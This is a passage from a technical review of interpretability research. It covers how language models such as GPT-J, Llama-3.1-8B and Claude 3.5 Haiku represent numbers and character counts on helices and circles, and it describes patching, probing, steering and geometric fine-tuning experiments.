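The matrix *C* places these coordinates in the residual stream. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so there are nine coordinates, two for each of the four circles and one for the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 because its component was large and because people write numbers in base 10. They call the shape a generalized helix. With a single period it would be an ordinary helix like the one described earlier for character counts.

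They tested the formula by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the formula's version of the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They compared this with other replacements:

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| Full activation for the right number | 8.34 |
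| Helix (nine coordinates) | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial is also a smooth curve with nine coordinates, so its poor result suggests that the periodic coordinates matter. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation did.

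This is stronger evidence for a periodic code than there is for the character count. PCA can turn any smooth sequence into slow waves, but smoothness alone wouldn't produce a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Gurnee and colleagues patched Haiku with the average vector for each count, not with fitted waves, so their experiment doesn't test whether the waves encode the count.

The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers. It did worse than nine principal components when the task was to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5, or solve *x* − *a* = 0.

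The line alone would be a poor basis for addition. In a preliminary test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80%. The high R² is misleading, as it was in the regression on Haiku's character count. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, it corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to make most sums wrong.

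### Adding with a clock

On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add this way, using a method called the Clock algorithm. Earlier researchers had proposed it for small transformers trained on modular addition.

Take 27 + 15 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees:

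1. The angle for 27 is 972 degrees. That is two full turns and 252 degrees, which is the position of 7.
2. The angle for 15 is 540 degrees. That is one full turn and 180 degrees, which is the position of 5.
3. The two positions add up to 432 degrees, or one full turn and 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 42.

Nothing has to be carried on this circle, because a carried ten is just another full turn. The other circles narrow down the rest of the answer:

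| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | It is 42 or 142 |

The line can then separate 42 from 142, which are far enough apart for a rough estimate to be sufficient.

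In GPT-J, a small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. At some layers, the nine-coordinate helix for *a* + *b* described the activation at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

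#### Why adding the vectors isn't enough

The residual stream adds vectors, but adding vectors doesn't add their angles. On the period-10 circle, the vector for 7 is (−0.31, −0.95) and the vector for 5 is (−1, 0). Their sum points to 216 degrees, which is the position of 6, halfway between them. The vectors for the last digits 7 and 2 point in opposite directions and cancel out.

To get the right angle, the model has to multiply coordinates:

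$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's MLPs use identities like these, but couldn't isolate the calculation. So they have good evidence that the model builds a helix for the sum, but much less evidence of how.

Other researchers found a rival method, the Pizza algorithm, in some small transformers. It uses an MLP to double the halfway angle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites more recent work claiming that small networks all converge on a single method, so researchers still disagree even about the simplest models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for *a* + *b* accounted for less of the effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be because Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two signals.

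### Llama adds months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out what month comes six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and could find the answer by going halfway round. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours.

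They first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. For each task, they trained a method to find a small subspace that could be swapped between prompts to change the answer predictably. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP combines the month with the number of months to add. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

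The circle of months is easy to find at the word "August". But at the last token, where the model computes its answer, a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the model has added the numbers.

The researchers then patched activations between tasks. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, moving the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. It never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct.

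Patching worked even for some questions that Llama gets wrong. Llama can't reliably say what month comes twenty months after October, but for questions like this, the patched addition problem produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum to a month.

#### Twenty-eight neurons

The representations of the sums have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even when the question is about a cycle of 12 months or 7 days. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on plain addition, then used them to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours, but they had to set the circular coordinates to ten times their normal size. Because of this scaling, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where the team did the work, calls the story "compelling,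 but incomplete".

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, do much of that layer's computation for addition. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum on its own circle.

In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply two signals, one that responds to the starting value and one that responds to the amount to add. The trigonometric identities involve products of this kind. In plain addition, though, both signals in every neuron respond to both numbers, so the neurons may not be using the identities in such a simple way.

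Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed only those two, Llama gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer. This shows that a fast wave can make a model's answer more precise. Under the capacity argument, the ripples in Haiku's count curve have a similar role, but nobody has removed them to test this.

The result for months also suggests that a model can contain a clear curve without using it. Llama represents the months in a circle but doesn't seem to use that circle for the addition. The evidence that Haiku uses its count curve is stronger, because the boundary heads' weights align that curve with the one for line width.

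### Where the decimal periods come from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, language models with other designs and simple word embeddings. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people often use round numbers.

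A peak doesn't mean the model can use the information. The researchers trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, scored near 0 even though its peak at period 10 was larger.

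The peak shows only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. If numbers with the same last digit are scattered widely around their average, the ten groups overlap and a probe can't separate them. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

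They also trained models from scratch on addition in different bases. Probes could read the remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. The researchers' explanation is that addition in base 10 splits into independent problems for 2 and 5, and addition in base 15 splits into problems for 3 and 5, but addition in base 16 can't be split this way because 16 has only one prime factor.

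So the periods depend on how people write numbers. That gives little reason to expect them in a character count, because Haiku calculates the count from token lengths, and the count never appears as digits in its input.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Haiku does arithmetic as well as breaking lines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds two numbers such as 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for sums such as "about 40 plus about 60". The other works out the last digit. It includes a feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

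The two paths together are enough to give 95, though neither would be enough alone. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any rough estimate from 91 to 99 leads to the right answer.

The account of Haiku is based on features, while the accounts of GPT-J and Llama are based on circles, but they may describe similar representations. Long-period waves give a number's rough size, and the period-10 wave gives its last digit. A sparse dictionary trained on a period-10 circle would tend to divide it into local features, such as one for numbers ending in 6. This doesn't prove that Haiku stores numbers on the same helix as GPT-J.

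Haiku's character count looks like the rough path in arithmetic without the last-digit path. If Haiku also computed the exact last digit of the count, it could correct most errors of a few characters. But computing that digit would require the exact length of every token in the line.

### Comparing counts with numbers

The main differences are as follows:

| | Character count in Haiku | Numbers in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B |
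|---|---|---|
| Shape | A curve in about six dimensions | Several circles and a line |
| Periods | Approximately one long wave and its harmonics | 2, 5, 10 and 100, with 20 and 50 also found in Llama |
| Where the value comes from | The lengths of all the tokens in the line | A single number token |
| Operation | Compare the count with the line width | Produce a new vector for the sum |
| Main components | Attention heads, starting in layer 0 | MLPs in the middle layers |
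| Precision | Typical error of about 5 characters | Usually exact |

Some of these differences probably cause others.

#### Precision limits the periods

A model can't use a fast wave to store a value that it knows only roughly. Suppose its estimates of a count are scattered around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. When a wave with period *T* is averaged over those estimates, its height shrinks by a factor of

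$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}.$$

For a standard deviation of 5 characters, the typical error of Haiku's probes after layer 1, this gives:

| Period | Share of the wave's height that remains |
|---|---|
| 150 | 98% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 25 | 45% |
| 10 | Under 1% |

A period-10 wave would therefore carry almost no information about the true count. A number token has an exact value, so a model can attach waves of any period to it. The periods may differ only because the model's estimate of a count is less precise than the value of a number token, even if models represent both for similar reasons.

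If the error fell to 1 character, the period-10 wave would keep 82% of its height. Faster waves should therefore become more useful as the estimate improves, which fits the sharper peaks and higher rings that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku's later probes. But a model with an accurate count could use any fast wave, so there would still be no obvious reason for the period to be exactly 10.

Another sign of decimal notation seems to be missing from the count. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the number vectors jumps at 100, which suggests that the model stores three-digit numbers differently. Gurnee and colleagues mention no such break in Haiku's count curve, which covers counts from 1 to 150.

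The other sign is the kind of mistake models make. When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, the number is exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more likely when the problem needed a carry. They suspect the error arises in the final step, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score well.

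A model that counted characters the same way should sometimes break lines exactly 10 characters too early or too late. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that most of Llama-3.1-8B's line-breaking errors are close to the target width. That pattern looks more like a rough estimate than a decimal code with the wrong tens digit, although a small excess of errors of exactly 10 characters could be hard to see.

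#### Why attention builds the count

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers, but counting the characters in a 150-character line means adding the lengths of about 33 tokens. Adding them one after another would take many sequential steps, and a transformer has a limited number of layers. Adding the lengths in pairs, then adding those totals in pairs, and so on, would still take six rounds, while Haiku has a rough count after one layer.

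Attention is faster because it combines many tokens at once, though less precisely. This helps explain why Haiku builds the count mainly with attention heads, which can roughly combine many lengths, while MLPs do most of the computation in addition. Adding two angles exactly requires products of coordinates, which MLPs can provide at a single token.

The models differ in which components do the main calculation, but GPT-J also needs attention to bring *a* and *b* together. Its first layer also changes the number vectors in an important way, since patching with the helix works much better after that layer than before it.

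#### Subtraction isn't the main difference

Line breaking involves a difference and addition involves a sum, but the trigonometry is almost the same. When a boundary head compares the count with the line width, its inner product calculates

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta = \cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

An attention head already multiplies queries by keys, so it gets these products without an MLP. If its weights reversed the sign of one sine coordinate, it would calculate $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ instead, so a head could in principle respond to a sum.

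The more important difference is that line breaking requires a fine estimate only near the end of the line, so a few boundary heads are enough, while addition requires the model to distinguish every possible answer. Two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible sums, and a vector with coordinates on several circles can distinguish them more efficiently than a separate head tuned to each sum.

GPT-J also uses the number helix for subtraction. When Kantamneni and Tegmark had it subtract 23 from a number, patching with the helix raised the right answer's score by 7.05, compared with 7.45 for the full activation.

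### A common solution or shared machinery?

Gurnee and colleagues point out that the representations of counts and numbers both form helix-like curves. Models may have learned these similar representations separately because the tasks pose similar problems, or they may use some of the same directions and components for both.

The first explanation is plausible because both tasks need to fit many ordered values in a small space and benefit from a representation that a linear map can shift, and circular waves meet both needs. Fu and colleagues show that models with very different designs can develop the same periodic features, so a resemblance can arise without shared parts. However, they compared how different models represent the same number tokens, whereas counts and written numbers are different quantities in the same model, which could use shared parts to represent them.

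Llama's handling of months is a good precedent for sharing a mechanism between tasks. Patching experiments showed that the model uses ordinary addition for months, although its circular representation of them had looked like evidence of a special method. Goodfire argues that training encourages this kind of reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters for everything it has to learn.

The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are the closest link between written numbers and counted lengths, because they seem to use both in a similar form. But these heads compare a position with a target, which doesn't show that the model measures lengths with the mechanisms it uses for addition.

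None of these studies patches activations between a character count and a written number, or directly compares the subspaces that represent them. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* examines month arithmetic and line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B, but treats them as separate tasks with separate subspaces.

The experiments by Feucht and colleagues suggest two ways to test for sharing. Researchers could check whether the probes trained on addition track the character count in wrapped text. They could also replace the count at the end of a line with the vector for a written number. In the aluminum prompt, replacing the count of 42 with the number 30 should make the model write the next word instead of breaking the line. A failure might only mean that the two curves point in different directions, so researchers would also need to repeat the test after aligning them. Success after alignment would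 be weaker evidence of sharing, because a flexible enough map can make many pairs of curves match.

The evidence so far favours separate mechanisms for at least the main calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the character count is easiest to read at layer 5, and removing its subspace there disrupts line breaking. The 28 addition neurons are in layer 18, so they can't have produced the count at layer 5. They could still affect a later step, such as working out whether the next word fits. A simple test would be to remove them while the model breaks lines.

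Counting and arithmetic could more plausibly share parts of their representations. Number tokens are already represented on a helix after the first layer, and its slowest waves encode a number's approximate size, much as the count curve encodes the approximate length of a line. A model could use some of the same directions for number size and line length without using the fast decimal waves to count characters.

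## What happens when a model is trained toward the ideal curve

The experiments on Haiku removed the count curve or swapped one point on it for another. Another test is to make a model's curve cleaner and see whether the model breaks lines better. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, researchers at Goodfire and several universities trained Llama-3.1-8B to place character counts on an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions, and its line breaks improved. They did the same with the circles that Llama uses for arithmetic with months.

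Training the model toward a straight line worked nearly as well as training it toward the helix, so it is hard to tell from this result whether the helix itself matters.

### How the training works

The researchers left most of the model alone. They used low-rank adaptation, a method from *LoRA* (2021) that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction, or adapter. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer multiplies it by

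$$W + s\,BA,$$

where *s* is a fixed scale and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. The number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$, is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

For line breaking, the researchers put rank-1 adapters in the attention heads and MLPs of layers 0 to 5. They trained one set on ordinary next-token prediction and another on geometry alone. Both used the same 1,600 web documents, wrapped at random widths from 20 to 150 characters, so any difference between the results should come from the training objective.

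The geometric training used three probes at layer 5. Two read the cosine and sine of the count, with a period of 155 characters, and the third read the count itself. In these coordinates, the ideal position for count *c* is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi c}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi c}{155},\ \frac{c}{155}\right).$$

Before training, the researchers rotated and scaled this helix to match the model's own average positions, then made it 20% larger. It stayed fixed from then on, and the adapters learned to reduce the loss

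$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \left[\frac{\lVert m_c - g_c\rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_c^{0}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

Here *n* is the number of counts, $m_c$ is the average position of tokens at count *c*, and $g_c$ is the ideal position. The constant $r_0$ measures how far apart the averages were originally. The first term pulls each average toward its place on the helix. The second pulls $\sigma_c$, the scatter of individual tokens around their average, toward half its original value, $\sigma_c^{0}$.

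Computing this loss requires the true count at every token, so the method still needs labelled data, but not labels for the model's output. The loss doesn't refer to newlines, line widths or the next word.

### Fewer large errors

The researchers tested all three versions of the model on 300 documents, at widths of up to 300 characters.

| | Original model | Geometric training | Ordinary training |
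|---|---|---|---|
| Average line-breaking error, in characters | 13.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Fit to the ideal helix (R²), counts 20–150 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Fit to the ideal helix (R²), counts 20–300 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Geometric training reduced the error in 95% of combinations of line width and number of earlier lines, and ordinary training reduced it in 97%.

After geometric training, the model broke lines too early more often than before, but by fewer characters. The original model sometimes broke a line 40 to 100 characters too soon, and the training removed many of these large errors. Better separation of neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, should have made small errors rarer too, so it is probably not the main benefit of a sharper curve.

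The long lines are also a problem for the helix explanation. An ideal helix would begin a second turn after 155 characters, but the activations show no second turn in the three supervised dimensions. The model's line breaks still improved at these widths. The missing turn also gives some reason to doubt that the period of roughly 155 characters T-Tech measured in several models is a fixed property of the count curve.

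#### Why the best helix didn't give the best line breaks

Ordinary training barely changed the helix but reduced the error most. This makes sense because ordinary training can also improve the model's estimate of the width, its prediction of the next word and its recognition that the text is wrapped.

The gap between the two methods was largest when the model had processed only one to three lines. With five or more, the average errors differed by only 0.4 characters. Every training document was wrapped, so ordinary training could teach the model to treat text as fixed-width after a single newline. The geometric loss did not teach this because it never rewarded a correct line break.

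Geometric training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary training left both scores almost unchanged. Reshaping the activations at every token may have disturbed information that other tasks need.

### A helix or just a cleaner count?

The rise in R² from 0.69 to 0.93 doesn't show that the curve became a better helix. The researchers calculated R² over individual tokens, so it depends on scatter as well as shape. Suppose that all of the original misfit, 31% of the variance, was scatter around a perfect helix. Making the helix 20% larger multiplies its variance by 1.44, and halving the scatter divides the rest by four. The new fit would be

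$$\frac{0.69 \times 1.44}{0.69 \times 1.44 + 0.31/4} \approx 0.93,$$

with no change of shape at all. The original curve wasn't a perfect helix, so this is only a rough calculation, but it shows how little the figure reveals about shape.

A better way to find out whether the helix matters is to train toward something else. The researchers tried several alternatives with the same adapters and documents:

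| Training target | Where the researchers applied it | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal helix | Three helix probes | 7.3 |
| The literal count at each token | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | Cosine and sine probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | Three helix probes | 9.0 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | Top three principal components | 9.6 |
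| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training toward a straight line gave 82% of the helix's improvement, and training on the literal count gave 90%. Even a helix in three random directions gave nearly half. The early layers may have to measure the line of text more accurately to produce an accurate count in any direction, and that could help the rest of the model too.

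The helix still did best, and a comparison that changed only the shape suggests that its shape contributed. Replacing the helix with the model's own averages, in the same three coordinates and with the same enlargement and target for scatter, gave an error of 9.0 characters instead of 7.3.

But the researchers had chosen the enlargement and scatter settings for the helix, and they used the same settings for most of the alternatives. When they enlarged the model's own averages further in the principal components, the error fell from 9.6 to 7.8. That drop is larger than the gap between the line and the helix, so better settings might close the gap.

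Training toward a line also controls only one coordinate, so the representation of the count can stay curved in the other directions. The experiment shows that researchers can improve the model's line breaks without specifying a helix, but it doesn't show that a model could break lines without one.

#### Two sets of three dimensions

The ablation results add to the doubts about the ideal helix. Removing the top three principal components of the average activations raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing the three probe directions had little effect at widths within the training range, but increased the error on longer lines.

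Both sets of directions carry information about the count, but the principal components capture how the average activation changes as the count rises, while a probe may use other directions to cancel noise.

An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the first be $a = c + z$ and the second $b = z$, where *c* is the count and *z* is unrelated noise that averages zero. The best probe is $a - b$, which gives the count exactly. Removing that direction leaves $a + b = c + 2z$, which still contains a noisy count. As the count changes, the average activation moves only along the first coordinate, and removing that coordinate leaves only noise.

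Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Shape of Beliefs*, their study of how Llama-3.2-1B represents the average of a list of random numbers. The directions that best distinguish one average from another don't necessarily show where the activations for each average lie.

Removing the principal components has the largest effect. Yet in the table of training targets, training those components toward an ideal helix hardly helped, while training them toward the model's own averages, which follow an irregular curve, did help. One likely reason is that the layers after layer 5 didn't change during training. They had learned to use the existing curve, so moving the counts to tidier positions in the directions those layers rely on could make the counts harder to use.

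### Patching in the cleaner helix

If the sharper helix caused the improvement, copying it into the original model should produce the same improvement. The researchers replaced the original model's three helix coordinates at layer 5 with those from the geometrically trained model. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, about a tenth of the improvement from training. Coordinates from the model with ordinary training gave the same result.

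The two-coordinate example helps explain this, because patching along $a - b$ passes only half of the change to a later component that reads *a*. If Llama's later layers read the count mainly from other directions, correcting the probes' coordinates would have little effect.

The researchers then found the directions along which the original and trained activations differed most. Patching the top 64 directions at layer 5 had almost no effect, and patching the top 1,024 recovered 68% of the improvement. Patching all 4,096 dimensions recovered all of it, as expected, because the adapters change nothing directly after layer 5. Training on three coordinates had therefore changed the activations in many directions, and most of the benefit came from changes that the loss did not target.

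At layers 14 to 20, just 64 directions recovered the same 68%. Perhaps attention heads in between use the better count to estimate the space left on the line, and that estimate takes up fewer dimensions. The researchers did not test what these later directions encode.

These results show only that a cleaner version of three particular coordinates isn't enough to improve line breaking much. The helix may still be relevant to the original model.

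### The same test on months

Questions such as "What month is four months after June?" gave better evidence that the shape of the target matters. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers them by adding ordinary numbers with decimal periods. The researchers tested 1,074 of these questions, with offsets of up to 95 months. Llama was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but it answered only 36.3% of all the questions correctly.

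The researchers trained a rank-1 adapter in the layer 4 MLP so that, at layer 18, the starting month and the offset would each lie on ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They trained it only on questions with sums up to 24. Accuracy on all the questions rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for the best adapter trained on correct answers.

Those were the best results from many configurations. When the researchers chose settings by performance on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. The two methods therefore still perform similarly, but the scores above 70% are probably too high. The geometric adapter generalized further beyond its training data. On sums from 49 to 96, it scored 67.9%, compared with 58.6% for the best ordinary adapter and 30.7% for an ordinary adapter of the same size.

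The alternative targets separated more clearly than they had for line breaking:

| Training target for the month and the offset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ideal circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The literal values | 45.9% |
| No training | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

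The last two results show that training the activations toward an orderly structure does not always help. With shuffled values, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing a month at random.

The difference between the tasks may come from the precision they need. A sum that is off by one gives the wrong month, so the fast decimal circles are more useful for month arithmetic than for line breaking, which tolerates small errors in the count.

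But circles can't fully explain the results for months either. Training only on the period of 2, which distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, raised accuracy to 63.0%. Knowing that the answer is an even-numbered month still leaves six possibilities, so this training must have improved other information the model uses.

Patching supports that conclusion. Copying the cleaner circles into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions of greatest difference raised it to 68.9%. Those directions mainly encoded the sum. When the researchers replaced each question's values along them with the average for all questions with the same sum, the model still scored 60.5%.

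The circle patch seems to come after the layer 18 MLP, where Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines the month with the offset. That would explain why the patch failed, since correcting the inputs after the model has combined them is too late. This explanation doesn't work for the character count, because later layers still have to compare the count with the line width.

### Moving along a curve without training

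Researchers can also test a curve by moving activations along it without retraining the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B with weekdays, months, letters and people's ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer, then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

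Moving along the curve took the model's answers through the values in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, the probability often jumped between values that weren't neighbours. This is because a straight path between two months on a circle, such as January and July, can pass through the centre, which is equally far from every month.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the curved and straight paths strayed from it. On the months task, the average distance was 0.36 for the curved path and 1.09 for the straight one. Across the four tasks, the curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer to normal outputs than the straight paths did.

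The researchers also worked backwards by choosing a normal sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did. For months, the fit to the curve had an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for the straight path. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

This is causal evidence that points on these curves have an orderly meaning for the model. But the comparison is biased toward the curve, because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer and the straight line usually misses those averages. The researchers also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the activations are already close to becoming an answer, so some resemblance between activations and outputs is expected.

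Sarfati and colleagues found a similar effect with their lists of random numbers. After seeing about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, Llama-3.2-1B predicts the next one with roughly the right average and spread. When its activations were steered in a straight line from an average of 300 toward 700, the predictions at the midpoint were centred on 500 but spread much too widely. Steering along the curve in the activations kept the spread near its original 100. Goodfire researchers worked on both steering studies and the training experiments, so the three sets of results are not independent.

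Neither steering study covered character counts, but the method could help determine whether Llama uses the whole helix or only the height along its axis. On an ideal helix with a period of 155 characters, the midpoint between the points for 20 and 130 characters is at the same height as the point for 75 but on the opposite side of the circle. If later layers use only the height, a model patched with that midpoint should behave as if the line held 75 characters. If they also use the angle, it should behave differently.
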